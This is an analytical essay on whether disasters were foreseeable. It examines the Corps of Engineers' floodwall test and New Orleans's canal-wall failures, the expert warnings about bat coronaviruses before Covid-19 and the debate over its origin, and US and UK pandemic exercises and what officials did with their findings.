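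Jackson nevertheless concluded that the existing rules were too cautious. Engineers measure the safety margin with a factor of safety, which is the ground's resistance divided by the load on it. A structure at 1.0 should be about to fail. For clay, engineers can calculate the factor using the soil's strength under either a brief or a lasting load, and the Corps normally required 1.5 for a lasting load. With 7 feet of water, the test wall had a factor of only 1.0 but stood up well. Jackson therefore judged that 1.2 was enough, which at this site meant 28 feet of steel for 7 feet of water. Driving the steel deeper would hardly reduce the wall's lean.

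He also warned that, to save money, the engineers had built the test wall at the foot of a levee, whereas most floodwalls in the district stood on top of one. A computer study would be needed to determine what difference that made.

### From the test to the new rules

The Corps's regional headquarters drafted rules allowing shorter piles before either study was published. The Institute for Water Resources' document list for the *Decision-Making Chronology* dates the draft rules 23 December 1987, six months before Jackson's report and 21 months before the computer study. The engineers had the results of both studies when they wrote the final version, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sheet Pile Wall Design Criteria* (1989).

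That final version went further than Jackson had. It kept the long-term calculation, with a factor of 1.2, for hurricane floodwalls exposed to waves. For walls without a significant wave load, as one would expect along a narrow canal, designers were to use only the short-term calculation. But Jackson had found "surprisingly good agreement" between the long-term calculation and the depth of steel needed to prevent failure. The short-term calculation gave the test wall a factor of 1.25 at 8 feet of water, where it nearly failed, so the 1.5 that the new rules required was a smaller margin than it looked.

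As a further safeguard, the rules required designers to drive the steel to a depth of about 2.5 to 3 times the height of the water against the wall, though they allowed less on some projects. The test wall had almost failed with a ratio of 2.9, within that range, although in soil chosen for its weakness.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that the Corps misread the test and so drove piles to only 17 feet instead of the 31 to 46 feet needed. They estimate that this saved about $100 million. The saving was real, but the figure needs caution because Jackson gave "over $100,000,000" as the expected cost of all the I-walls then planned. The saving could hardly equal that entire cost unless costs later rose a great deal. Woolley and Shabman, working from the project's records, mention only "substantial cost reductions".

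The engineers missed the gap because a tarpaulin hid it, according to an explanation that Rogers and colleagues take from the Berkeley engineer Robert Bea. Jackson's drawings do show a sheet of black plastic on the wet side of the wall, with its lower edge buried in the soil, to stop water leaking through the joints in the steel. Jackson mentions no gap in the conclusions, which fits Bea's account but doesn't prove it. The plastic might also have kept water out of any gap that formed, in which case the test wall never carried the full load that the canal walls did.

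Few people could have caught the error. A 1978 budget cut had eliminated the board of outside geotechnical consultants at the US Army Corps of Engineers' research station, and nobody else outside the agency reviewed the test. After Katrina, Corps engineers put water against a 150-foot section of wall still standing on the London Avenue Canal, and the engineering firm URS (2007) wrote up that later test. In later computer models, Corps researchers raise the water in steps and check at each one whether a gap has opened and how far down it has spread.

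### Did the test foreshadow the failure?

The strongest claim that the failure had been foreseen came from the Independent Levee Investigation Team, which was led from the University of California, Berkeley, and funded by the National Science Foundation. Its final report is Seed, Bea and colleagues (2006), *Investigation of the Performance of the New Orleans Flood Protection Systems*. Earlier that year, IPET had stated that this way of failing had not been anticipated in the design. According to the Senate chapter, Raymond Seed and Bea objected that the 1985 test had predicted exactly the sort of failure seen at the 17th Street Canal.

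That overstates what the test could show. According to the Senate chapter's account of their argument, the engineers had built a model levee and a concrete floodwall, sized to represent the New Orleans canals. But Jackson describes bare steel at the foot of a levee, on a site that the Corps picked for its soft clay, its low cost and its usefulness to neighbouring projects. The wall leaned and the ground under it began to yield, but no embankment slid. IPET's summary, which Rogers and colleagues quote, is more accurate: "the pieces were not put together to solve the puzzle" of how the walls would fail. IPET's engineers added that, "with hindsight", the test showed bending in a structure that designers had treated as rigid.

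Seed and Bea had a stronger case about the soil. They noted that the Corps had known about the region's difficult geology since the 1950s, so weak clay under a canal levee should not have been a surprise. IPET found that the designers had taken soil samples too far apart and then averaged their strengths. Because a levee slides along its weakest layer, an average can overstate its stability. Reed Mosher, one of IPET's principal investigators, mostly blamed the technology of the time, while the Berkeley engineers replied that the know-how to build stronger levees had existed. The Berkeley engineers seem right at least about the averaging, since the designers could have looked for the weakest layer without a new theory of gaps.

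Contractors had also raised concerns about the ground at the 17th Street Canal. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Organized for Failure* (2006) reproduces Irons's account of two such warnings. In the early 1980s, the city's Sewerage and Water Board planned to dredge the canal to carry more rainwater. Eustis Engineering, which was studying the soil for the project, warned that digging might strip away the natural seal on the canal's bed and sides. Pressure could then build up in the sand beneath and cause a "blow-out". The firm recommended a trial dredging first. The Corps issued permits for the work in 1984 and 1992, but it is unclear how much attention it paid to the warning.

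The second came from Pittman Construction, a contractor on the floodwall. Court papers from 1998 show that by 1993 the company had told the Corps that the soil and foundation were "not of sufficient strength, rigidity and stability" to build on. It also complained that the Corps had not given it complete soil data for its bid. The Corps disputed this.

Neither warning described the failure of 2005. Eustis was worried about seepage after dredging on a stretch of the canal near Veterans Memorial Boulevard. Pittman was in a contract dispute, which gave it a reason to call the ground bad. But both warnings were good reasons to drill more holes, and a few more in the right place might have revealed the weak clay.

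### Risks that nobody added up

The decision about the piles was the last of several that left the city more exposed. IPET's engineers concluded that a chain of decisions "systematically increased the inherent risk in the system without recognition or acknowledgment".

The plan that Congress approved in 1965 included gates to keep storm surges out of Lake Pontchartrain. After a court halted work on the gates in 1977, the Corps switched to higher levees along the lake, a change it formally approved in 1985. Without gates at the entrances to the lake, a full surge could reach the drainage canals. The Corps recommended new gates at the mouths of two of the three canals to shut out the surge. Local agencies wanted walls along the canal banks instead, so that the pumps could keep removing rainwater during a storm, and Congress ordered the walls in the early 1990s. Some people later blamed environmentalists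 and the Orleans Levee Board for these choices. Choosing walls over gates exposed nearly 11 more miles of defences to the surge. The Corps then built most of that length as I-walls, under the new rules for shorter piles.

Each step had a defensible reason. Woolley and Shabman found no sign in the records that engineers thought any of the steps would make the defences less reliable, and no evidence that anyone in the Corps had fully assessed the combined effect of walls along the canals and shorter piles. Formal methods for calculating reliability were still rare outside fields such as nuclear power, but Woolley and Shabman do not accept that as a complete excuse, because engineers were familiar with the basic idea.

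The Corps's local office did know that something was wrong with the heights. The ground was sinking, and government surveyors corrected the official heights of their reference points in the early 1980s, but in 1985 the office decided to keep building to the old heights. It reasoned that rebuilding finished sections would cost too much and that using the new heights only for later sections would protect the city unevenly. IPET later found levees as much as two and a half feet too low. By the early to mid-1990s, the office knew in general terms that the finished project would give less protection than Congress had authorised. Woolley and Shabman found no record before 2005 that it had formally told Corps headquarters, Congress or the local agencies.

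The yearly inspections could not have revealed the danger either, because inspectors looked for problems such as poor maintenance and did not test whether the walls were stable. They rated the completed sections acceptable every year from 2001 to 2004.

Lewis Link, the University of Maryland engineer who directed IPET, called the city's flood defences "a system in name only". In the statement reproduced in Processing Magazine's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, he blamed unfinished sections, uneven levels of protection and the lack of any backup. Without a backup, the city would flood if any one stretch of its defences gave way.

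### A document that nobody read as a warning

Measurements on file before the canal walls collapsed showed that a wall had leaned, the ground had yielded and failure had seemed close at a certain load. But nobody in the 1980s is known to have concluded from them that a gap could open, water could flood the levee and the soil could slide. The Corps had much of the data but lacked the insight that Bazerman and Watkins's definition of a predictable surprise also requires. The collapse of the walls therefore does not meet that definition, even if the flooding of the city does.

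That only partly excuses the Corps. Jackson wrote plainly in 1988 that the wall had come close to failing and that it stood in the wrong place on the levee. A reader could conclude from this, without imagining a gap, that shorter piles were a gamble on thin evidence. Engineers often leave a generous safety margin to guard against failure mechanisms they have not thought of, and the Corps used this test to reduce that margin.

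Residents and reporters could not have learned from the test report how the floodwalls would fail. It was approved for public release, but a layperson would have found in it only that the existing rules were "too conservative". The engineers who wrote the new rules were best able to understand the test, and they took it as good news.

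## What had been written about pandemics before Covid-19?

Virologists, unlike the Corps's engineers, treated their own worrying evidence as a warning. Within four years of the 2003 SARS outbreak, they had written that bats carried close relatives of the virus and that one of these might start another outbreak. Health officials issued broader warnings, including an especially stark one in September 2019. How much credit these warnings deserve depends on how closely they matched Covid-19 and how many other dangers the same experts warned of.

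### How an animal virus becomes a human epidemic

Zoonotic spillover is the passage of a disease-causing organism from an animal to a human being. People often stretch the word to cover the epidemic that follows, but ecologists writing in *Dynamic and integrative approaches to understanding pathogen spillover* keep the two apart. Two reviews, *Why emerging infectious diseases are becoming more complex in the twenty-first century* and *Ecological countermeasures to prevent pathogen spillover and subsequent pandemics*, describe the route from animal to epidemic as a series of barriers. In outline, a virus has to get through five steps:

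1. An animal species, the reservoir, keeps the virus in circulation and lives near people or their livestock.
2. The animal sheds infectious virus. Its immune system normally keeps the amount low, but hunger or the loss of its habitat can raise it.
3. A person comes into contact with the virus through a bite, droppings, a biting insect or an intermediate host, a second animal species that caught the virus first.
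4. The virus gets into the person's cells and multiplies. To get in, it must attach to a molecule on the cell's surface, called a receptor.
5. The person passes the virus on, and the people who catch it do the same.

Nipah virus completed the first four steps in Malaysia in 1998. According to *Emerging and re-emerging vector-borne and other zoonotic RNA viruses*, fruit bats shed the virus onto fruit near pig farms, pigs ate the fruit, and people caught the virus from the pigs. The outbreak caused 265 cases of brain inflammation and 105 deaths, and stopping it required culling more than a million pigs. In Bangladesh and India, people later caught Nipah without contact with pigs, by drinking raw date palm sap that bats had contaminated.

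The fifth step depends on *R*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The first patient infects *R* others, they infect *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the numbers shrink, and the average size of the whole outbreak is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

When *R* is 0.5, the average outbreak has two cases. At 0.9 it has ten, and at 0.99 it has a hundred. Above 1, an outbreak grows until people become immune or change their behaviour, unless it dies out early by chance. A small rise in *R* therefore matters a great deal if it takes *R* above 1, and this can happen without any change in the virus. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of Ebola in West Africa in 2014, when a virus previously confined to remote villages reached cities (The Conversation's *New virus catalogue reveals which pathogens pose the greatest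 threat* (2026)).

Most viruses that infect people do not spread widely among them. Woolhouse's group keeps a list of the human-infective RNA viruses, the type behind most recent pandemics. The latest edition, *A complete catalogue of human-infective RNA viruses* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), lists 239 known species. People catch 147 of these, or 62 percent, only from animals. Another 32 have spread between people but only in outbreaks that died out, and 60 are permanently established in humans or can cause epidemics. The breakdown was similar before Covid-19. The 2018 edition, *Epidemiological characteristics of human-infective RNA viruses*, lists 123, 31 and 60 species in the same three groups.

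The share of individual spillovers that do not lead to spread among people must be far higher than 62 percent, because the catalogue lists each species once, however many people it infects. Rabies, for example, infects tens of thousands of people a year but has never started to spread among them.

### What scientists wrote from 1992 to 2019

AIDS ended the hope that rich countries had finished with infectious disease. In 1992 the US Institute of Medicine published *Emerging Infections*, which attributed new diseases to six causes, among them international travel, changes in land use and the decay of public health services. Those causes could explain almost any new disease, so the report was better as an argument for vigilance than as a forecast. *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* recounts that researchers also noticed during the 1990s that many of the new diseases came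 from tropical wildlife.

In 2008, Kate Jones and colleagues counted 335 events between 1940 and 2004 in which a disease newly emerged in people. About 60 percent of these came from animals, according to *Integrating one health in national health policies of developing countries*, which mistakenly calls them 335 pathogens. *COVID-19 and the Curse of Piecemeal Perspectives* puts the number of distinct pathogens at 183 and attributes 72 percent of the animal-borne events to wildlife and the rest to domestic animals. Wildlife therefore accounts for about 43 percent of all the events (72 percent of 60 percent). These figures show where to expect new diseases, but they are little help in predicting which of them will spread, because a disease that infected one village counted as much as AIDS.

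SARS gave researchers reason to worry about coronaviruses. Between November 2002 and July 2003 it infected 8,098 people and killed 774, according to *Identification of New Respiratory Viruses in the New Millennium*. Doctors had no antiviral drug for it, and health workers stopped it almost entirely by tracing patients' contacts and quarantining them. The virus came back over the following months. Laboratory accidents caused infections in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and people in Guangzhou caught it from animals after the authorities lifted a ban on serving palm civets, small wild mammals, in restaurants.

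Researchers then found viruses similar to the SARS virus in horseshoe bats. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2006), in *Review of Bats and SARS*, wrote that the discovery highlighted "the possibility of future outbreaks caused by different coronaviruses of bat origin". A year later, Vincent Cheng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong published what became the best-known warning at the end of a long review of SARS. They called the combination of the bat viruses and the custom of eating exotic mammals in southern China "a time bomb", and urged preparation for new viruses "from animals or laboratories".

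In 2007, bat viruses still seemed to need an intermediate host, such as the civet, in which to adapt before they could infect people. The bat strains known then could not use ACE2, the receptor through which SARS enters human cells. In 2013 a team led from the Wuhan Institute of Virology grew a live virus from bat droppings collected in Yunnan, in southwest China, and showed that it could use human ACE2. *Bat origin of human coronaviruses* (Hu, Ge and colleagues, 2015), which reviewed this work, noted that some of the bat strains closely resembled SARS even in the spike, the protein that attaches to the receptor. The experiment showed that a bat virus could get through the fourth step, at least in a dish, but not whether it would spread from one person to another.

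*Bat Coronaviruses in China*, a 2019 review, reported a general belief that bat coronaviruses would cause the next outbreak, and called China "a likely hotspot". It noted that most of the bats lived near people and that many Chinese consumers preferred freshly slaughtered meat. It described the remaining challenge as predicting when and where the outbreak would happen.

The people who issued these warnings specialised in coronaviruses, and specialists tend to consider their own subject especially important. Influenza researchers had also issued warnings, and some of the threats they described proved less serious than feared. A health minister in 2019 who wanted to act on expert advice would have heard about several viruses and had no agreed way to rank them.

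### What officials wrote

Early official warnings had some effect. In the 1990s, according to the online magazine Think Global Health, the Clinton administration began to treat infectious disease as a national security threat, and WHO started to revise the main treaty on outbreaks. Member states changed that treaty radically after SARS, and Congress passed a pandemic preparedness law in 2006. But witnesses told Congress in the summer of 2018 that the country was still unprepared, and an exercise called Crimson Contagion confirmed this the next year.

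In February 2018 WHO published a list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The last of its eight entries was "Disease X", which stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. A placeholder for any unknown pathogen would have fitted almost any new pandemic, so this entry alone did not predict Covid-19, though many people later said it did. Woolhouse makes the stronger claim that WHO had proposed a SARS-like coronavirus as a candidate for Disease X, and that scientists were alarmed in early 2020 because the virus was "exactly what they had been looking for". SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, also had an entry on the list, but the list also included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika and others.

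The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel set up by WHO and the World Bank, published its first report, *A World at Risk*, in September 2019. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory germ, whether it emerged naturally, escaped by accident or was released on purpose, could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The figures came from scaling up the 1918 influenza pandemic. Covid-19's 22.1 million excess deaths over four years are less than half the lower figure, so the board overestimated the toll, though by much less than the planners of Hurricane Pam did.

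*A new twenty-first century science for effective epidemic response* (Bedford, Farrar and colleagues, 2019) appeared in *Nature* on 6 November 2019, about a month before the first known cases in Wuhan. In it, six public health experts wrote that epidemics would become "more frequent, more complex and harder to prevent and contain" because of urban growth, travel, climate change and weak health systems. They were describing a trend over decades, so the warning would have been just as correct in 2015.

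### Could researchers have found the virus first?

If the next pandemic virus was already circulating in animals, researchers could in principle look for it there. The US Agency for International Development had paid for such a search since 2009 through its PREDICT programme, which sampled wildlife and people in dozens of countries. In January 2018, supporters of a much larger plan, the Global Virome Project, presented it at a conference in Bangkok. They hoped to catalogue most of the viruses that might infect people, the animals that carry them and where they occur, over ten years and at a cost of about $1.2 billion.

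*Global hotspots and correlates of emerging zoonotic diseases* argues for identifying the regions and animals most likely to produce new diseases. Governments mostly respond after a disease has emerged, when travel may already have carried it abroad. With this information, they could watch the likely sources and perhaps contain an outbreak close to where it starts. A catalogue of viruses might also give researchers an early start on tests and vaccines.

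In *Pandemics*, the evolutionary biologists Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) argued for spending on surveillance of infections in people instead of on prediction. They accepted that broad surveys of animal viruses would teach scientists a good deal about how viruses evolve, but doubted that the surveys would help to stop outbreaks. In the summary published by KFF, *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, they write that "no amount of DNA sequencing" can reveal when or where the next outbreak will appear.

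Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a survey finds 500,000 animal viruses, of which ten could cause a pandemic, and a laboratory test flags all ten and correctly clears 99 percent of the rest. The test will also flag about 5,000 harmless viruses, so only about one in 500 flagged viruses will be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has the same problem, and no real test of a virus's pandemic potential is close to 99 percent accurate.

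SARS-CoV-2 tested both positions. Chinese researchers had found one of its closest known relatives in a bat in 2013, and nobody concluded that a pandemic was near. There was little reason to, since the strain is too distantly related to have been the pandemic's direct source. This counts against the idea that a survey would identify the next pandemic virus in advance. However, coronaviruses were recognized as a possible cause of a pandemic only because researchers had spent years sampling bats.

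Later research has narrowed the search. For *Temporal Dynamics, Discovery, and Emergence of Human-Transmissible RNA Viruses*, Woolhouse's colleagues assembled data on 743 viruses, 260 of which can infect people. The University of Edinburgh's *Virus ancestry could help predict next pandemic* reports that viruses that spread between people often emerge from lineages in which a related virus already does so. A close relative that infects people without spreading between them does not seem to raise the risk. Woolhouse writes that his team had noticed a similar pattern in 2019, and that it turned out to describe SARS-CoV-2 perfectly. The pattern did fit SARS-CoV-2, but it would have fit a new relative of measles equally well.

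He has better evidence in the group's short list of viruses that have caused only limited outbreaks. The list has never had more than a few dozen names, yet it included Ebola, Zika, chikungunya, Oropouche and mpox before they caused major epidemics. By contrast, he knows of no RNA virus that people once caught only from animals and that later began to spread between people, though the Edinburgh researchers caution that bird flu could be the first. Zhang and colleagues add that the discovery of new human viruses has slowed, from 42 species in the 1960s to 31 in the 2000s and fewer in the 2010s. This may mean that fewer remain to be found than people assumed, but nobody has yet analysed it properly.

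Holmes and his co-authors have the better case on where to spend additional money. Covid-19 had been spreading for weeks before doctors noticed it. In 2026, Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship and Bundibugyo ebolavirus in central Africa also spread for weeks before doctors noticed them. Both viruses were already on the Edinburgh list, but that did not help anyone spot the first patients sooner.

### Where did SARS-CoV-2 come from?

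Nobody has established how the virus first infected a person. The most thorough official review, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), was written by an advisory group of outside experts and considered four explanations.

| Explanation | The advisory group's view in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spillover from bats, directly or through another animal | Best supported by the available evidence |
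| Accident during laboratory or field research | Impossible to assess without more information, so not ruled out |
| Import on frozen food | No supporting evidence |
| Deliberate manipulation in a laboratory, followed by a leak | Not supported, because the virus's unusual features also arise in nature |

The case for spillover centres on the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many early patients with no known link to the market lived close to it. Swabs from some of its stalls contained both the virus and genetic traces of species that can catch it, which the experts call the most compelling evidence so far. Tests of 43,850 blood samples taken in Wuhan before December 2019 reportedly found no infections, so the virus was probably not circulating widely before then.

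But no one has found an infected animal from the market. The market closed on 1 January 2020, and many of the animals were probably gone before anyone could test them. A swab that contains both virus and animal DNA shows that the two were in the same stall, though an infected stallholder could have left the virus there. The experts also think the market may have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere.

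Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on several of the market studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak (Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026)). That estimate is only as reliable as the records of the earliest cases, which came from the Chinese government and are incomplete. The WHO group had read the same studies and drew a much weaker conclusion.

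Hardly anyone outside China has been able to test the laboratory hypothesis. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the pandemic began. WHO (2025) asked China for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions in its laboratories. China has not provided them. WHO's director-general, quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, said WHO had not seen other governments' intelligence reports either. The FBI favours a laboratory incident with moderate confidence and the US Department of Energy with low confidence. The WHO experts said nobody had shown them any support for it beyond speculation.

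A study published in May 2025, the month before the WHO group's report, supports the wildlife-trade explanation. Jonathan Pekar, Worobey and colleagues argued that SARS and SARS-CoV-2 followed very similar routes. According to a summary in the Catalan newspaper Ara, they argued that each virus passed from bats to wild mammals in southwest China, and that traders soon carried infected animals hundreds of miles to city markets.

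The political argument has moved towards a laboratory leak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents one as the pandemic's true origin, and begins by criticising an influential 2020 scientific paper by Andersen, Rambaut, Holmes and others. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of orchestrating COVID cover-up* reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, a former US director of national intelligence, accused Anthony Fauci, who led the US infectious disease institute during the pandemic, of suppressing information about the origin. The two sides clashed again at a Senate hearing in July. Even if the accusation is true, it does not show how the first person caught the virus. The published evidence favours spillover, but a laboratory accident remains possible.

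Experts had warned of both natural spillover and laboratory accidents, so the origin of Covid-19 matters less for judging foresight than the dispute over it suggests. SARS had escaped from laboratories in three places by 2004, and Cheng's group and the Monitoring Board each mentioned accidents. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The origin matters far more for assigning blame. Several of the clearest warnings about bat coronaviruses came from researchers at the Wuhan institute, and if the laboratory hypothesis is right, research meant to prevent a pandemic caused this one.

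### How closely the warnings fitted

By the end of 2019, a careful reader could have learned that a coronavirus from bats was a leading candidate for the next pandemic, that it might already be able to infect human cells, and that China's wildlife trade was a likely route. Most warnings about New Orleans before Katrina were less specific, because they described the hazard but rarely mentioned the weak canal walls. The coronavirus findings were enough to justify closer control of wildlife markets and research on vaccines for the whole coronavirus family.

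The warnings were less precise about location than they sound. Most of the concern was about southern China, where the bats lived and SARS had begun, but Wuhan is in the centre of the country. "The next outbreak" could also have meant something as small as the civet infections in Guangzhou.

The largest gap concerned how the virus would spread. SARS killed nearly 10 percent of the people known to have caught it, but patients seldom passed it on before they were clearly ill, so health workers could find and isolate them in time. The Monitoring Board had warned of a "highly lethal" germ, but SARS-CoV-2 killed a much smaller share of those it infected than SARS did. It still killed thousands of times as many people, largely because carriers were hard to recognise, as many passed the virus on before they felt ill or without ever feeling ill.

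## Did pandemic plans, exercises and scores show who was ready?

In October 2019, the first worldwide ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics put the United States first and Britain second. But in exercises between 2016 and 2019, officials in both countries had worked through simulated outbreaks and concluded that they could not cope with a severe one. The exercises proved a better guide than the ranking, although the largest skipped the opening weeks of a pandemic, when containment is still possible.

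### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, about four months before the first known cases of Covid-19. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes the scenario. Tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home with it, and American doctors first detect it in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital treatment and 586,000 to die. Covid-19 later killed more than a million Americans, though over about three years.

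The exercise became famous for this resemblance, but some of it is unsurprising. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 probably began in or near China, as SARS did, so any planner might have started the scenario there. The findings about the American government were more specific, and most did not depend on the virus being influenza.

Federal plans named HHS as the leader of the response, but it lacked the power FEMA has after a hurricane to assign tasks to other departments. Some participants thought HHS ran everything, while others thought it ran the medical side and FEMA ran the rest. During the exercise, HHS and FEMA each sent the White House their own briefings for senior leaders, and some of the information differed. The two agencies also used computer systems that could not exchange data, so staff copied requests from one to the other by hand.

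Funding was just as uncertain. FEMA can draw on a disaster relief fund once the president makes a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid. But the act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, and HHS had little emergency money of its own. HHS would have to ask Congress for more, a process that often takes two months or longer. Participants put the cost of making the vaccine at $6.2 billion, and HHS concluded it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines, drugs and equipment. Any delay would let other countries buy scarce supplies first.

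HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act was unlikely, but President Trump made one on 13 March 2020.

The plainest warning was about supplies. American factories could not make enough vaccines, drugs, protective equipment, needles, syringes or N95 masks for a severe pandemic. Imports would not make up the shortfall, because every country would need the same things at once, and HHS expected governments to keep their stocks for their own citizens.

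The findings came too late to change much. Robert Kadlec, the official in charge of the exercise, signed the covering message on 9 December 2019, and the after-action report is dated January 2020, which left only weeks, too little time to build a mask industry. However, HHS already knew about the leadership problem and had designed the exercise to examine it, after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had shown that the government struggled when FEMA was not in charge. HHS told recipients to share the results only with people who needed to know and to keep unattended copies in a locked container. The public could first read them on 19 March 2020, when *The New York Times* published a draft from October 2019. HHS released the final version in September 2020 in response to a freedom of information request.

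### Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus

Britain had held two relevant exercises three years earlier. The fullest account of them comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, with the power to compel evidence. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) describes the findings of each exercise and what officials did about them.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, dealt with MERS, a coronavirus disease that people catch from camels and that killed about 35 percent of known patients in its early outbreaks. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled a real MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether to isolate contacts without symptoms, whether to make isolation compulsory, and whether to house the contacts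 in hotels. The exercise produced 12 actions for officials to take, including developing a test and a plan for using it on a larger scale, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was far bigger. More than 950 people spent three days on a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. They concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The 22 detailed lessons covered shortages of capacity in hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead. Hospitals planned to make room by moving patients into social care, which would itself need a great deal of support. Officials also relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of looking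 at the plans.

| | Alice | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2016 | October 2016 | August 2019 |
| Disease | MERS, a coronavirus | Pandemic influenza | H7N9 bird flu |
| Scale | 50 cases, about 650 contacts | Up to half the population affected, 200,000–400,000 deaths | 110 million ill, 586,000 deaths |
| Where play began | The first three patients | Seventh week of the pandemic | 47 days after the first US case |

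The last row of the table matters most because it shows that both large exercises began about seven weeks into the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread. American officials confirmed the country's first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020, so the same point in the real pandemic was 7 March. An exercise that starts that late can test hospitals, supplies and the chain of command, but not whether a government would detect and contain the first cases.

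Alice did begin with the first patients, and it raised many of the questions that ministers faced in 2020, but it stopped at 50 cases. Hallett found that no British exercise had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. No one in the health department or Public Health England, the national public health agency, considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that spread like the influenza in Cygnus but required the methods from Alice.

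### What Britain did with the findings

The health department was responsible for assigning Alice's 12 actions but never did. Its senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that officials had partly carried out some of them. They did not complete the paper on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. The department had also begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but it suspended that work in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise" and had still not resumed it in 2020. That September, the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asia's response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

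South Korea learned more from the same MERS outbreak. It added isolation beds and created a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used both in January 2020. In England, the new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Public Health England had planned for a few hundred cases at most and had taken no steps to expand laboratory capacity in an emergency.

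Cygnus led to more activity. In February 2017, a ministerial committee on national emergencies discussed pandemic influenza, which Theresa May, then prime minister, called the greatest risk the country faced. Its members agreed that the government should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways of limiting transmission. But nobody at the meeting mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion, that existing plans would not cope.

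A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan. It covered extra capacity in health and social care, the handling of deaths, staff absence and emergency legislation, but omitted all three of the points that ministers had just agreed. By August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies was warning that the health department had committed too few resources. The deadline for finishing the work slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. The ministerial committee never met after February 2017, and the board went a year without meeting from November 2018. It next met on 23 January 2020, the day Wuhan went into lockdown.

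One improvement began during Cygnus. Officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. Hunt refused, and officials later wrote new protocols for making such decisions.

Many of the people who would have to act on the findings never received them. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies, took part in Exercise Cygnus. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court, and learned of Exercise Alice only in autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

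### "The wrong pandemic"

Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government had only one pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza. Officials believed it would also work for other respiratory diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

The strategy's aim was at least as important as the disease. Its authors assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, up to 2.5 percent of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, that makes:

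67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

They also assumed that stopping a new virus abroad or on arrival in Britain would almost certainly be impossible. They therefore planned to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. When officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale rather than prevent them.

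Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger error than planning for influenza. Hancock had reason to blame a doctrine that others had written, and Hallett includes him among those who should have had it examined. But his argument is a good one, because even a coronavirus strategy with the same aim would have contained no system for testing and tracing at scale. A serious attempt to slow influenza would have left the country with some tools that worked against Covid-19.

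The two errors were also connected. Influenza passes from one person to the next within two or three days, which leaves little time to find contacts before they infect others. Planners thinking of influenza could reasonably doubt that tracing would work. They had less reason to doubt it for coronaviruses, because health workers had used tracing to stop SARS.

Britain traced and isolated people only under a separate programme for rare and dangerous infections such as Ebola and MERS, which was designed for small numbers of patients. The pandemic strategy was designed for millions of cases and had no plan for containment. Neither covered Covid-19, and Hallett received no adequate explanation for this gap.

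The government largely abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived. Mark Woolhouse, the Edinburgh epidemiologist, told the inquiry that lockdown was improvised, with no guidelines for when to impose it and no clear expectation of what it would achieve. George Osborne, a former chancellor, said the Treasury had never planned for a population staying at home for months, and he knew of no Western finance ministry that had. Officials had noted in November 2018 and again in November 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", but they meant only minor changes.

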